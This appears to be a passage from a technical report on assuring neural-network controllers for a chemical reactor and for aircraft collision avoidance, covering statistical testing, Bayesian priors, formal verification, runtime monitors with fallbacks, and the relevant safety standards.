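For the reactor, the main doubt is about the simulated chemistry. Suppose the simulator is wrong about one real upset in 200, and the network fails on all of those. The network could handle a million simulated demands perfectly and still fail on 0.5% of real ones, which would use up the trip's whole allowed PFD. Running more simulations would not reveal the error, and the plant has few real upsets to check the simulator against.

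Simulation also wastes most of its effort on easy cases. Rare-event sampling deals with this by simulating the dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. The best-known form is importance sampling. If P(x) is how often condition x occurs in service and Q(x) is how often the test uses it, then

P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · Q(x)

where 1(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The Q(x) cancels, so the sum is unchanged, but the testers can now draw cases from Q and give each failure a weight of P(x)/Q(x).

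Suppose one upset in 10,000 combines cold feed with fresh catalyst. The testers run 2,000 simulated upsets and use this combination in half of them, so each failure there has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the network fails on 100 of those 1,000 cases and on none of the other 1,000, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 10⁻⁵ per upset. With ordinary sampling, the testers would have to run 100,000 upsets on average to see one failure.

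The saving depends on the testers knowing P(x) and where to look. If cold feed with fresh catalyst is really ten times as common as they think, its true contribution to the failure rate is ten times their estimate. If the network's worst region is a combination that nobody suspected, a test that concentrates on cold feed may be less likely to hit it than ordinary sampling. Salako and Muhammad note that approaches of this kind typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model. Simulation is very good for finding failures and comparing versions of a network, but a failure rate measured in a simulator applies only to the simulator until someone has checked it against the plant.

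### How prior evidence shortens the test

The zero-failure rule does not use anything people knew about the network before the test. An assessor who has good reasons to expect a low failure rate can use Bayesian statistics to combine them with the test results. The usual form requires a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely the assessor considers each possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on it.

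Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor only states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no worse than an ambitious goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a clean test, Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst case puts a probability of θ on the rate ε itself and the remaining 1 − θ practically at p, the limit that the tester wants to rule out. After a time T without failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is

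θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for T gives

T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

For the reactor, p is 0.1 demands a year. Suppose the developers aimed for 0.01.

| Prior confidence that the network meets 0.01 a year | Plant-years without a demand |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8 |
| 75% | 21 |
| 50% | 33 |
| 10% | 57 |

The zero-failure rule requires 30 plant-years of testing. A strong prior removes most of that time, but a weak one adds to it. An assessor who was already 95% confident before testing would not need a test at all, so the assessment depends heavily on justifying the prior.

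A record of good development work is only modest evidence that a new network will meet its goal. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if all we know about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, we should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten earlier networks that all met their goals would give 11/12, or 92%. But the company would have needed 300 plant-years without a demand to show, with 95% confidence, that even one of those networks had met a target of 0.01 demands a year. The estimate also requires the ten networks to be similar enough to the new one, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

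Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source of prior confidence. Their example of 90% confidence relies on simple safety subsystems that back up the learned part of a car. These subsystems contain no machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. A mathematical proof about the network could also raise the prior confidence. Companies that limited what the network can do may therefore need the shortest tests, even if another company trained its network better.

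A company can also start with a weak claim and strengthen it as the record grows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. Flight tests before certification might cover 1,000 flights, far too few to predict the 100 million or more that an aircraft type may eventually make. But they may be enough to predict the first six months with a small fleet, and the record from those months can then support the next six with a larger fleet. The reactor company could do the same by running the network behind a SIL 3 trip at first. After ten plant-years without a demand, it could claim no more than 0.3 demands a year, and a SIL 2 trip would be enough.

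### What driverless miles can show

Self-driving cars are the best-known attempt to demonstrate safety by accumulating experience. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to drive. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the 3/p rule a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the human rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ fatal events per hour, which would be in the SIL 2 band.

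When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Twenty million miles without a death would have been weak evidence, since human drivers would have an 80% chance of the same result. Under conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who began 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who began only 10% confident would need 476 million.

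Deaths during the test make it much longer. Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% lower than the human rate, and Zhao and colleagues assume 43 deaths over that distance. With the same number of deaths, even the assessor with the strong prior would need 79 billion miles. The prior, which shortened the test when there were no deaths, now lengthens it because the method no longer allows favourable assumptions about the cases the prior does not cover.

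Less severe crashes are more common, so their rate can be measured over fewer miles. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles, and human drivers have a serious injury crash once in 5 million miles (both figures are illustrative). Human drivers would have about 20 such crashes over that distance. If the fleet has had five, its rate is at most about half the human one, with 95% confidence. If it has also had no fatal crashes, the record shows only that its fatal crash rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human rate. The same mileage can therefore show that the cars injure fewer people without showing that they kill fewer. A low injury rate is encouraging, but fatal crashes may have different causes.

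These comparisons also assume that the fleet drives on similar roads to the human drivers and that its software stays the same. In practice, companies update the software as the miles accumulate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that miles from different versions might still be counted together if safety subsystems without machine learning catch most of the dangerous errors, because the failure rate of the whole car might then stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new version of the learned part can make different errors, which the subsystems may be worse at catching.

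## Proving properties of the network

A test covers only the inputs that happened to come up. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. The properties that it proves have the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. One requirement for the reactor's network was that it never reduce the cooling while the temperature is above 170 °C and rising. (The reactor's numbers are illustrative, as before.) Here X contains every combination of readings with a rising temperature between 170 and 180 °C, and Y contains every command that keeps or increases the cooling. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is outside Y. It finds one, proves that there is none, or runs out of time.

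Such a proof establishes that 1(x) in Pai's formula for the failure probability is 0 for every input in X, so how often each input occurs no longer matters. Unlike a test result, the proof still holds if a new supplier delivers colder feed, as long as X includes feed that cold.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), nodes that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative value with 0. Suppose a toy version of the reactor's network has a single input x, which rises from 0 at 170 °C to 1 at 180 °C. It has two hidden nodes, h₁ and h₂, and its output y is the change in cooling:

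h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y is never negative when x is between 0 and 1. It is true because y climbs from 0 to 0.5 as the temperature rises to 175 °C, then stays at 0.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. Here h₁ is between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, which is −0.5, so the proof fails. The bound is loose because h₁ is 0 only at 170 °C and h₂ is 0.5 only at 180 °C, and the reactor cannot be at both temperatures at once.

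Splitting the problem at x = 0.5, where h₂ switches on, solves this.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | y from interval bounds | True y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| x from 0 to 0.5 (h₂ off) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| x from 0.5 to 1 (h₂ on) | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

In both halves, y cannot be negative, and together the halves cover every input, so the property is proved. The upper bound in the last row is still twice the true value, but the property does not depend on it.

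Each node that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so n such nodes can require checking 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case.

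Practical tools are designed to split as rarely as possible. The constraint solver Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. While searching for a counterexample, it lets some nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairs them. It splits on a node only after repairing it five times. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

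Bound propagation, the other main approach, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and tracks how they depend on the input. In the toy network, h₂ is never above the line x/2. So y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative, and the proof needs no split. When the lines are too loose, the tool uses a method called branch and bound, which splits a node, calculates new bounds for both halves and discards any half in which the property holds.

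### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have tried these methods most often on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It reads the distance, angle, heading and speeds of two aircraft and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so developers trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to reproduce it.

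This is an unusually favourable case for a learned controller. The table is a complete specification, and each network has only five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier testers had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
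|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | True for all | 7.8 hours |
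| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | True | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the property was flawed. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep recommending a turn after the intruder is far away.

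All of these properties concern a single advisory. Even if a network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, the turn may come too late, or a later advisory may reverse it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They made the task as easy as they could for the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once and an intruder that flies straight.

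Their method first rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks have only a finite number of possible inputs. It then works backwards from every possible collision. For each one, it calculates where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this step one second further back each time. If it reaches a point where the aircraft are still out of the system's range, it has found a collision that the system fails to prevent. Bak and Tran then replayed these cases on the original networks, without rounding.

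They found real collisions within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn that took it back in. They proved the rounded system safe under narrower conditions, such as when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the top of its range. That proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found another real collision. They did not analyse the original table in the same way, so some of the faults may come from the table rather than the compression.

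Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically. In the collisions the simulations found, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the proof method had found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, about one simulated encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision.

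A SIL allows some failures, but the figure of one in 88,000 is not a PFD, because most random encounters would end safely whatever the system did. Bak, Tran and Hobbs (2021) take the stricter view that nobody can certify such networks for aircraft without exhaustively verifying their safety. An assessor working to IEC 61508 would probably agree at least that the developers must correct a known fault, since it will recur whenever two aircraft meet in the same way.

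A year before Bak and Tran's results, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposed a design that tolerates an imperfect network. Before the system enters service, engineers identify the regions where the networks might depart from the table in an unsafe way. In flight, a simple check determines whether the aircraft is in one of these regions. If it is, the system uses a stored extract of the table; otherwise, it uses the networks. This takes less memory than storing the whole table. However, the system can be only as safe as the table, and its safety depends on the check and the extract as well as on the training.

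### Proofs about the network and the plant together

A reactor needs the same kind of analysis, called closed-loop verification, because the network's commands change the readings it receives next. The usual method starts with a set of states, such as every reactor state between 150 and 155 °C, and calculates a set containing every command the network could give. It then uses the plant's equations to calculate a set containing every state those commands could lead to by the next control step, and repeats. The result is called the reachable set. If it contains no dangerous state, the controller is safe for the period analysed, whichever starting state the reactor is in.

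Each enclosure of the reachable states is slightly too large, and the excess can grow from step to step. If an enclosure includes a dangerous state, the controller may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too loose. Tools therefore also run ordinary simulations to look for a real failure.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual comparison of such tools. Four tools attempted 12 control problems, and no network had more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs.

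| Controller | Time covered by the analysis | Tools that proved the property |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control when the car ahead brakes | 5 s | All four, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Small drone with 12 state variables | 5 s | Two, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 10 s | One, from a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | None |

For the pole, the successful tool shrank the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of the original set. In the docking problem, simulations looked stable, but the calculated reachable set grew out of control.

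These analyses also cover very short periods. The drone's controller acts 50 times in five seconds. If a reactor batch lasts eight hours and the network sends a command every five seconds, a proof for one batch must cover 5,760 steps.

A certificate can avoid this problem. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state of the plant, and for the reactor it has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or less in every state where a batch can start.
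- B is positive in every dangerous state.
- From any state where B is zero or less, the network's next command leads to another state where B is zero or less.

The third condition covers only one control step, but it applies again after every step, so the reactor can never reach a dangerous state. A controller that acts in steps also needs a check on what happens between them. A Lyapunov function is similar but proves stability. Its value falls along every path until the plant settles at its target, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

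Finding a suitable function is difficult. For the reactor, B would have to combine temperature with the amount of unreacted material and the available cooling, because 165 °C may be safe late in a batch and dangerous early on. Developers can train a second neural network to act as B and then use a verification tool to check the three conditions. This is a good use of machine learning, because nobody has to trust the training. If the learned function is wrong, the check fails, and the company has lost only some time. (Barrier functions can also correct a controller's commands during operation, which makes them part of a monitor.)

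### Network sizes and solve rates in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well tools verify networks on their own. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The most successful tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

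| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | about 350 s | 62 of 62 |
| Small images, short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
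| Images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

A solved case can be a proof or a counterexample. In the fourth row, 127 of the 152 solved cases were counterexamples. In 2017, Reluplex needed hours or days for some of the ACAS Xu properties and never finished others, but three tools now solve every case in under two minutes per case.

The certificates are the closest match to the reactor. They cover control tasks with up to six state variables, and each case combines the certificate, the controller and the plant in one network. The benchmark includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning. The best tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six, presumably those from before fine-tuning. The reactor's network, with a dozen inputs, would be a harder problem, but probably not a hopeless one.

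An assessor also has to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues list competition answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 of these, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, has none on the list, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it in two months. A clean record in a competition does not show that a tool is free of faults, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It would be better for the tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, which the organisers hope to require eventually.

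### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. The reactor's network could satisfy a property for temperatures above 170 °C while one recipe starts to run away at 165 °C. It could also satisfy the property by never reducing the cooling, but still not increase it enough. A barrier certificate is stronger because it concerns the dangerous event itself, but engineers still have to define which states are dangerous.

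Closed-loop proofs also depend on the equations for the plant. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, a network must bring a pendulum into a target range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does so when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, which modeled the updates as continuous, showed that the same network fails. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on Lyapunov stability, a small network replaces the equations of a drone, so a successful proof applies to a drone that behaves exactly like that network.

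Engineers can allow for some of this uncertainty. If chemists know the heat of reaction to within 10%, the proof can cover every value in that range, while a simulation tests only the values that someone chose. A wider range makes the enclosures looser and the proof harder to complete. If the true value is outside the range, the proof does not apply to the real reactor.

A smaller problem is that many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding error small but did not guarantee that their results were unaffected. The plant's computer may also round differently from the one used for verification. The reactor's developers could leave a margin, for example by proving that the network always increases the cooling by at least 1%, not just that it never reduces it. Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem because it runs the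 network on every rounded input.

Proofs are much harder for networks that use camera images. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so most proofs about images cover tiny changes to a particular picture. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Some researchers put an image generator in front of the network, so that a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, determine the whole picture. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but those images may not include some real conditions, such as a wet taxiway at sunset.

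The reactor's network reads only a dozen instruments, so engineers can define its inputs easily. But a proof about those readings doesn't cover the reactor itself if a sensor reads 20 °C too low. The sensors, computer and valves must also have low enough failure rates.

### When a proof could justify a higher level

If the company wants the network to run the reactor without a trip, the network must meet SIL 3 in continuous mode. Showing this by testing would take 6,000 plant-years without a dangerous failure. The company could instead use a barrier certificate to prove that the network never lets the reactor reach a dangerous state, as long as the plant model is accurate and the reactor stays within the conditions the proof covers. This is the best argument for a higher rating without a monitor.

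The first condition is hard to meet. Suppose the proof covers feed temperatures from 5 to 35 °C, and a faulty heater takes the feed outside that range once in 50 years. That is 0.02 times a year, 40 times the rate of dangerous failure that the company can accept. Not every such fault would burst the vessel, but the company would need evidence that the rest are harmless. Without that evidence, it must extend the proof or install a monitor that detects unusual feed and stops the reactor.

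A network that only decides when the trip closes the valve is a better candidate for proof. If it uses four readings, each rounded by the trip to 100 levels, there are 100 million possible inputs, and a computer that checks a million a second can try them all in under two minutes. The company can thus prove that the network closes the valve in every state that the chemists have marked as an early runaway. The network's share of the trip's PFD was 0.0025, so no more than one runaway in 400 can be allowed to develop without passing through a marked state in time. The company can investigate whether this limit is met by studying the chemistry, without studying the network.

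Adelard's objection applies here too, since an engineer could program the marked states directly. The network is useful only if it does something extra, such as recognising unusual runaways outside the marked states or, as with ACAS Xu, saving memory. The rating would depend on the marked states, and the company could claim no credit for the network's behaviour in other states without other evidence.

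For a small network of this kind, a proof would support SC 2 much more strongly than good development practice alone would, and it would make SC 3 at least arguable. An assessor could directly check the behaviour that matters for safety instead of inferring it from how the team worked. The standards do not yet specify how much weight such a proof should carry, so the company would have to agree this with the assessor in advance.

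Training determines whether the property is true, and it can make a true property easier to prove. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one trained in the standard way and the other trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. Training for a higher average score can have the opposite effect. Ladner and colleagues describe an image network whose wider version classified 85.4% of images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the original. But the share of images for which a tool could prove that small disturbances would not change the correct answer fell from 66% to 60%, and the tool ran out of time more than twice as often.

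Developers can also retrain the network as often as they like until the proof succeeds, because a sound tool will never prove a false property. With a statistical test, each retry would give a bad network another chance to pass by luck.

Even so, the extra confidence comes from the stated property, the plant model and the proof, so training alone has not raised the rating. Two identical copies of a network give the same commands, but if the company has a proof for only one, an assessor has grounds to give only that copy a higher rating. The company does not necessarily need a second component to gain this confidence, so architecture is not the only way to a higher rating, at least for networks this small.

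## Designing an independent monitor and a fallback

If neither tests nor proofs can justify a rating for the network, the company can accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. The best-known such design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) described as using simplicity to control complexity.

### The four parts of Simplex

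*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

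A controller is hard to check because often nobody can tell whether a particular command is right. Simplex avoids this problem by checking only whether a simpler controller could still recover the plant after the command. If so, Simplex allows the command, even a poor one.

| Part | Job | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Runs the plant as well as possible | The network sets the feed and cooling |
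| Monitor | Detects when the plant is about to become unrecoverable | The trip's own temperature sensor and logic |
| Switch | Takes control away from the learned controller | The trip's output overrides the network's feed command |
| Fallback | Brings the plant to a safe state | The trip's valve closes and stays closed |

The safety rating applies to the monitor, switch and fallback, and the network does not need one. These three parts can be simple because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the safe controller does not have to do everything the advanced one does; the reactor's fallback, for example, makes no product.

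Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple parts, that the simple parts run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the engineers have assumed. If the network and the trip shared a computer, the network could overwrite the trip's memory or use up the processor time the trip needs. Running the trip on a separate computer prevents both problems.

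A fallback can also be a complete controller. The Boeing 777 has sophisticated flight control software and a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The newer software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions where the older laws can stabilise it.

### When the monitor has to act

The same condition applies to every Simplex design: the monitor must switch while the fallback can still keep the plant safe. Suppose the reactor's vessel can withstand 200 °C, the temperature can rise by at most 2 °C a second, and closing the feed takes effect 6 seconds after the trip detects a problem. (These numbers are illustrative too.) The temperature can rise by 12 °C in that time, so the trip must act at or below

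200 − 2 × 6 = 188 °C

This assumes a perfect sensor that the trip reads continuously. If the sensor can read up to 3 °C too low, the trip must act at a reading of 185 °C. If the trip checks the sensor only once a second, the temperature can rise another 2 °C between checks, which lowers the limit to 183 °C. The trip is set at 180 °C, which leaves a margin of 3 °C.

Sensor errors in the other direction also reduce the operating range. If the sensor reads 3 °C too high, the trip closes the valve when the reactor is actually at 177 °C. The network therefore has to keep the reactor below 177 °C to avoid needless trips, although the vessel is safe up to 200 °C.

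| Reason | Operating range lost |
|---|---|
| 6-second delay | 12 °C |
| Sensor may read too low | 3 °C |
| One second between checks | 2 °C |
| Spare margin | 3 °C |
| Sensor may read too high | 3 °C |
| Total | 23 °C |

A sensor accurate to 1 °C would recover 4 °C of this range, and a valve that acts two seconds sooner another 4 °C. Better training would not recover any of it, though a steadier network could run closer to 177 °C without setting off the trip.

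The figure of 2 °C a second must cover the worst commands the network could give, such as full feed with no cooling. If engineers measured it while the network was controlling the reactor well, the trip's safety would depend on the network's training.

A monitor could recover some of the lost range by also measuring how fast the temperature is rising. At a steady 0.5 °C a second, the reactor heats up by 3 °C in 6 seconds, so a monitor with no measurement error could trip the reactor as late as 197 °C. But runaways accelerate, so engineers have to allow for the fastest rise that could develop within those 6 seconds. Calculating a rate also magnifies errors. If two readings a second apart can each be wrong by 0.3 °C, the rate can be wrong by 0.6 °C a second, and the predicted rise over 6 seconds can be wrong by 3.6 °C.

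### States from which the fallback can recover

The limit of 188 °C also assumes that closing the feed stops the temperature from rising. In reality, any unreacted material already in the vessel keeps reacting. Suppose that without cooling, each percent of the batch that has not yet reacted can heat the reactor by another 1.5 °C. If we ignore the feed that enters while the valve is closing, the fallback works as long as

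h = 200 − T − 1.5m ≥ 0

where T is the temperature in °C and m is the percentage of the batch that has not reacted. At 180 °C, closing the feed is enough if no more than 13% of the batch is unreacted. With 25% unreacted it is already too late at 165 °C, because the remaining reaction could heat the vessel to 202.5 °C. This is one way a recipe could run away below the trip's setting.

The states with h ≥ 0 form the recoverable set for this fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such a set from the larger set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed, but it can no longer stop. If its brakes slow it at *a* m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop within *d* metres is √(2*ad*). For *a* = 5 and *d* = 40, this is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h.

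If the fallback takes over while the plant is in a recoverable set, the plant must never leave that set. The reactor's set meets this requirement. After the feed closes, m can only fall, and each percent that reacts raises T by at most 1.5 °C. Therefore h cannot decrease, and any cooling increases it.

In the basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor predicts the plant's next state under each command from the learned controller. If that state is in the recoverable set, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The reactor's trip is a cruder version that measures only the temperature and doesn't use the commands.

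Engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance, as with h above, or the monitor can simulate the fallback during operation. The simulation has to end in a state that engineers already know is safe, such as a parked car, an aircraft circling at a safe height or a cold reactor with its feed closed. Simulation is often the only practical choice for complicated plants, but it takes time to run and its errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that verify commands during operation and return to a stored safe plan if the check does not finish in time.

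A monitor based on h would be better than the trip, but it would require the value of m, which the plant cannot measure directly. The monitor could estimate m from the feed delivered and the heat removed, but then the flow meters and the calculation would become part of the safety function and need to meet its SIL. The company might prefer to fit a narrower feed pipe, so that unreacted material cannot build up. It could also add a second fallback that injects a chemical to stop the reaction, which would enlarge the recoverable set.

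### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Closing the feed is a drastic response if slightly more cooling would have been enough. A control barrier function allows a gentler one. It is a measure of the safety margin that a filter uses to correct the network's commands before they reach the plant. The usual form applies to plants whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. At every moment, the filter chooses the command u that is closest to the network's command and satisfies

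∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

- x is the state of the plant, such as its temperature.
- u is the command that reaches the plant, such as the cooling as a share of its maximum.
- f(x) is how fast the state would change if u were zero, and g(x) is how strongly u affects that rate.
- h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. (This is the opposite sign convention to the barrier function B used in proofs.)
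- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, which describes how the margin changes as the state changes. The first two terms together are the rate at which the margin is growing or shrinking.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, and not at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose the company wants a filter to keep the reactor at or below 178 °C, just under the trip's setting. The margin is h = 178 − T. The reaction heats the reactor by 1 °C a second, full cooling lowers the temperature by 1.5 °C a second, and the engineers choose α(h) = 0.1h. The inequality becomes

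1.5u ≥ 1 − 0.1(178 − T)

If the network keeps commanding 20% cooling, the filter does the following.

| Temperature | Least cooling allowed | Cooling applied |
|---|---|---|
| 165 °C | none | 20% |
| 170 °C | 13% | 20% |
| 173 °C | 33% | 33% |
| 178 °C | 67% | 67% |

The filter leaves the network's output unchanged at lower temperatures and changes it more as the reactor approaches 178 °C. A multiplier above 0.1 would make the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

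The filter works only if some possible command satisfies the inequality. In a runaway that heats the reactor by 2 °C a second, the filter would need 133% of the available cooling at 178 °C. Even with full cooling, the temperature would keep rising by 0.5 °C a second and reach the trip setting four seconds later. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns of a similar problem with an earlier method, in which errors in following the planned path can leave the optimiser without a solution.

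The filter is therefore best used in addition to the reactor's trip. The filter could prevent many shutdowns, while the trip handles runaways that cooling cannot stop.

### What the standards say about architecture

In its clause on control measures, ISO/IEC TR 5469 favors a robust architecture, which can tolerate a failure without losing safety, over improving the quality of the AI alone. This comes close to saying that safety gains should come from architecture rather than training. It gives no measurements to support this, but the advice is consistent with how hard it is to demonstrate a network's failure rate by other means.

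The clause describes three designs, which developers can use separately or together:

- A conventional backup takes over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions. It can be another controller or simply a power cut.
- A supervisor restricts the AI to commands within safe limits. This is sometimes called a safety cage.
- Several AI components do the same job, and the system combines or votes on their outputs.

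The reactor's trip is an example of the first, and its filter is an example of the second. Voting would probably add the least, because three networks trained on the same faulty simulator could all make the same mistake.

A fixed limit on commands can be too strict in some conditions and too weak in others. A rule that cooling must never fall below 60% would waste energy late in a batch, when little material is left to react, and might still be too weak during a runaway. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can constrain an AI so tightly that its behaviour copies the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. It also notes that simple limits are usually unsuitable where the plant responds slowly to commands. It suggests barrier functions for such plants. Because these functions do not actively steer the plant back towards safety, it recommends using them to detect when a conventional controller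 should take over.

Aviation has a more detailed document, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It was written mainly for drones and applies to any "complex function" not developed to normal aviation standards, including a neural network. Its architecture resembles Simplex but adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses it. In the reactor, the input manager could reject a temperature reading that jumps by 50 °C in a second, since the real temperature cannot rise that fast.

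F3269 requires designers to work out where the protection works. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble, then

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

A condition is covered only if at least one monitor and at least one fallback work in it. This is not quite enough for protection, since the monitor must also select a fallback that works in the condition it has detected. Designers must ensure that the system operates only in covered conditions. The reactor recipe that runs away at 165 °C is not covered, so the company would have to stop making it or improve the protection.

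The monitor, switch, input manager and fallback must all meet the level of rigour that the safety assessment requires. F3269 recommends deriving that level from the hazard that a failure of the complex function would cause. A better-trained network therefore does not justify a less rigorous monitor unless the company can claim that the monitor will have to intervene less often.

F3269 also advises designers not to use this architecture to make up for a poorly designed complex function. Such a function would need the monitor and fallback to step in more often, and they could fail each time.

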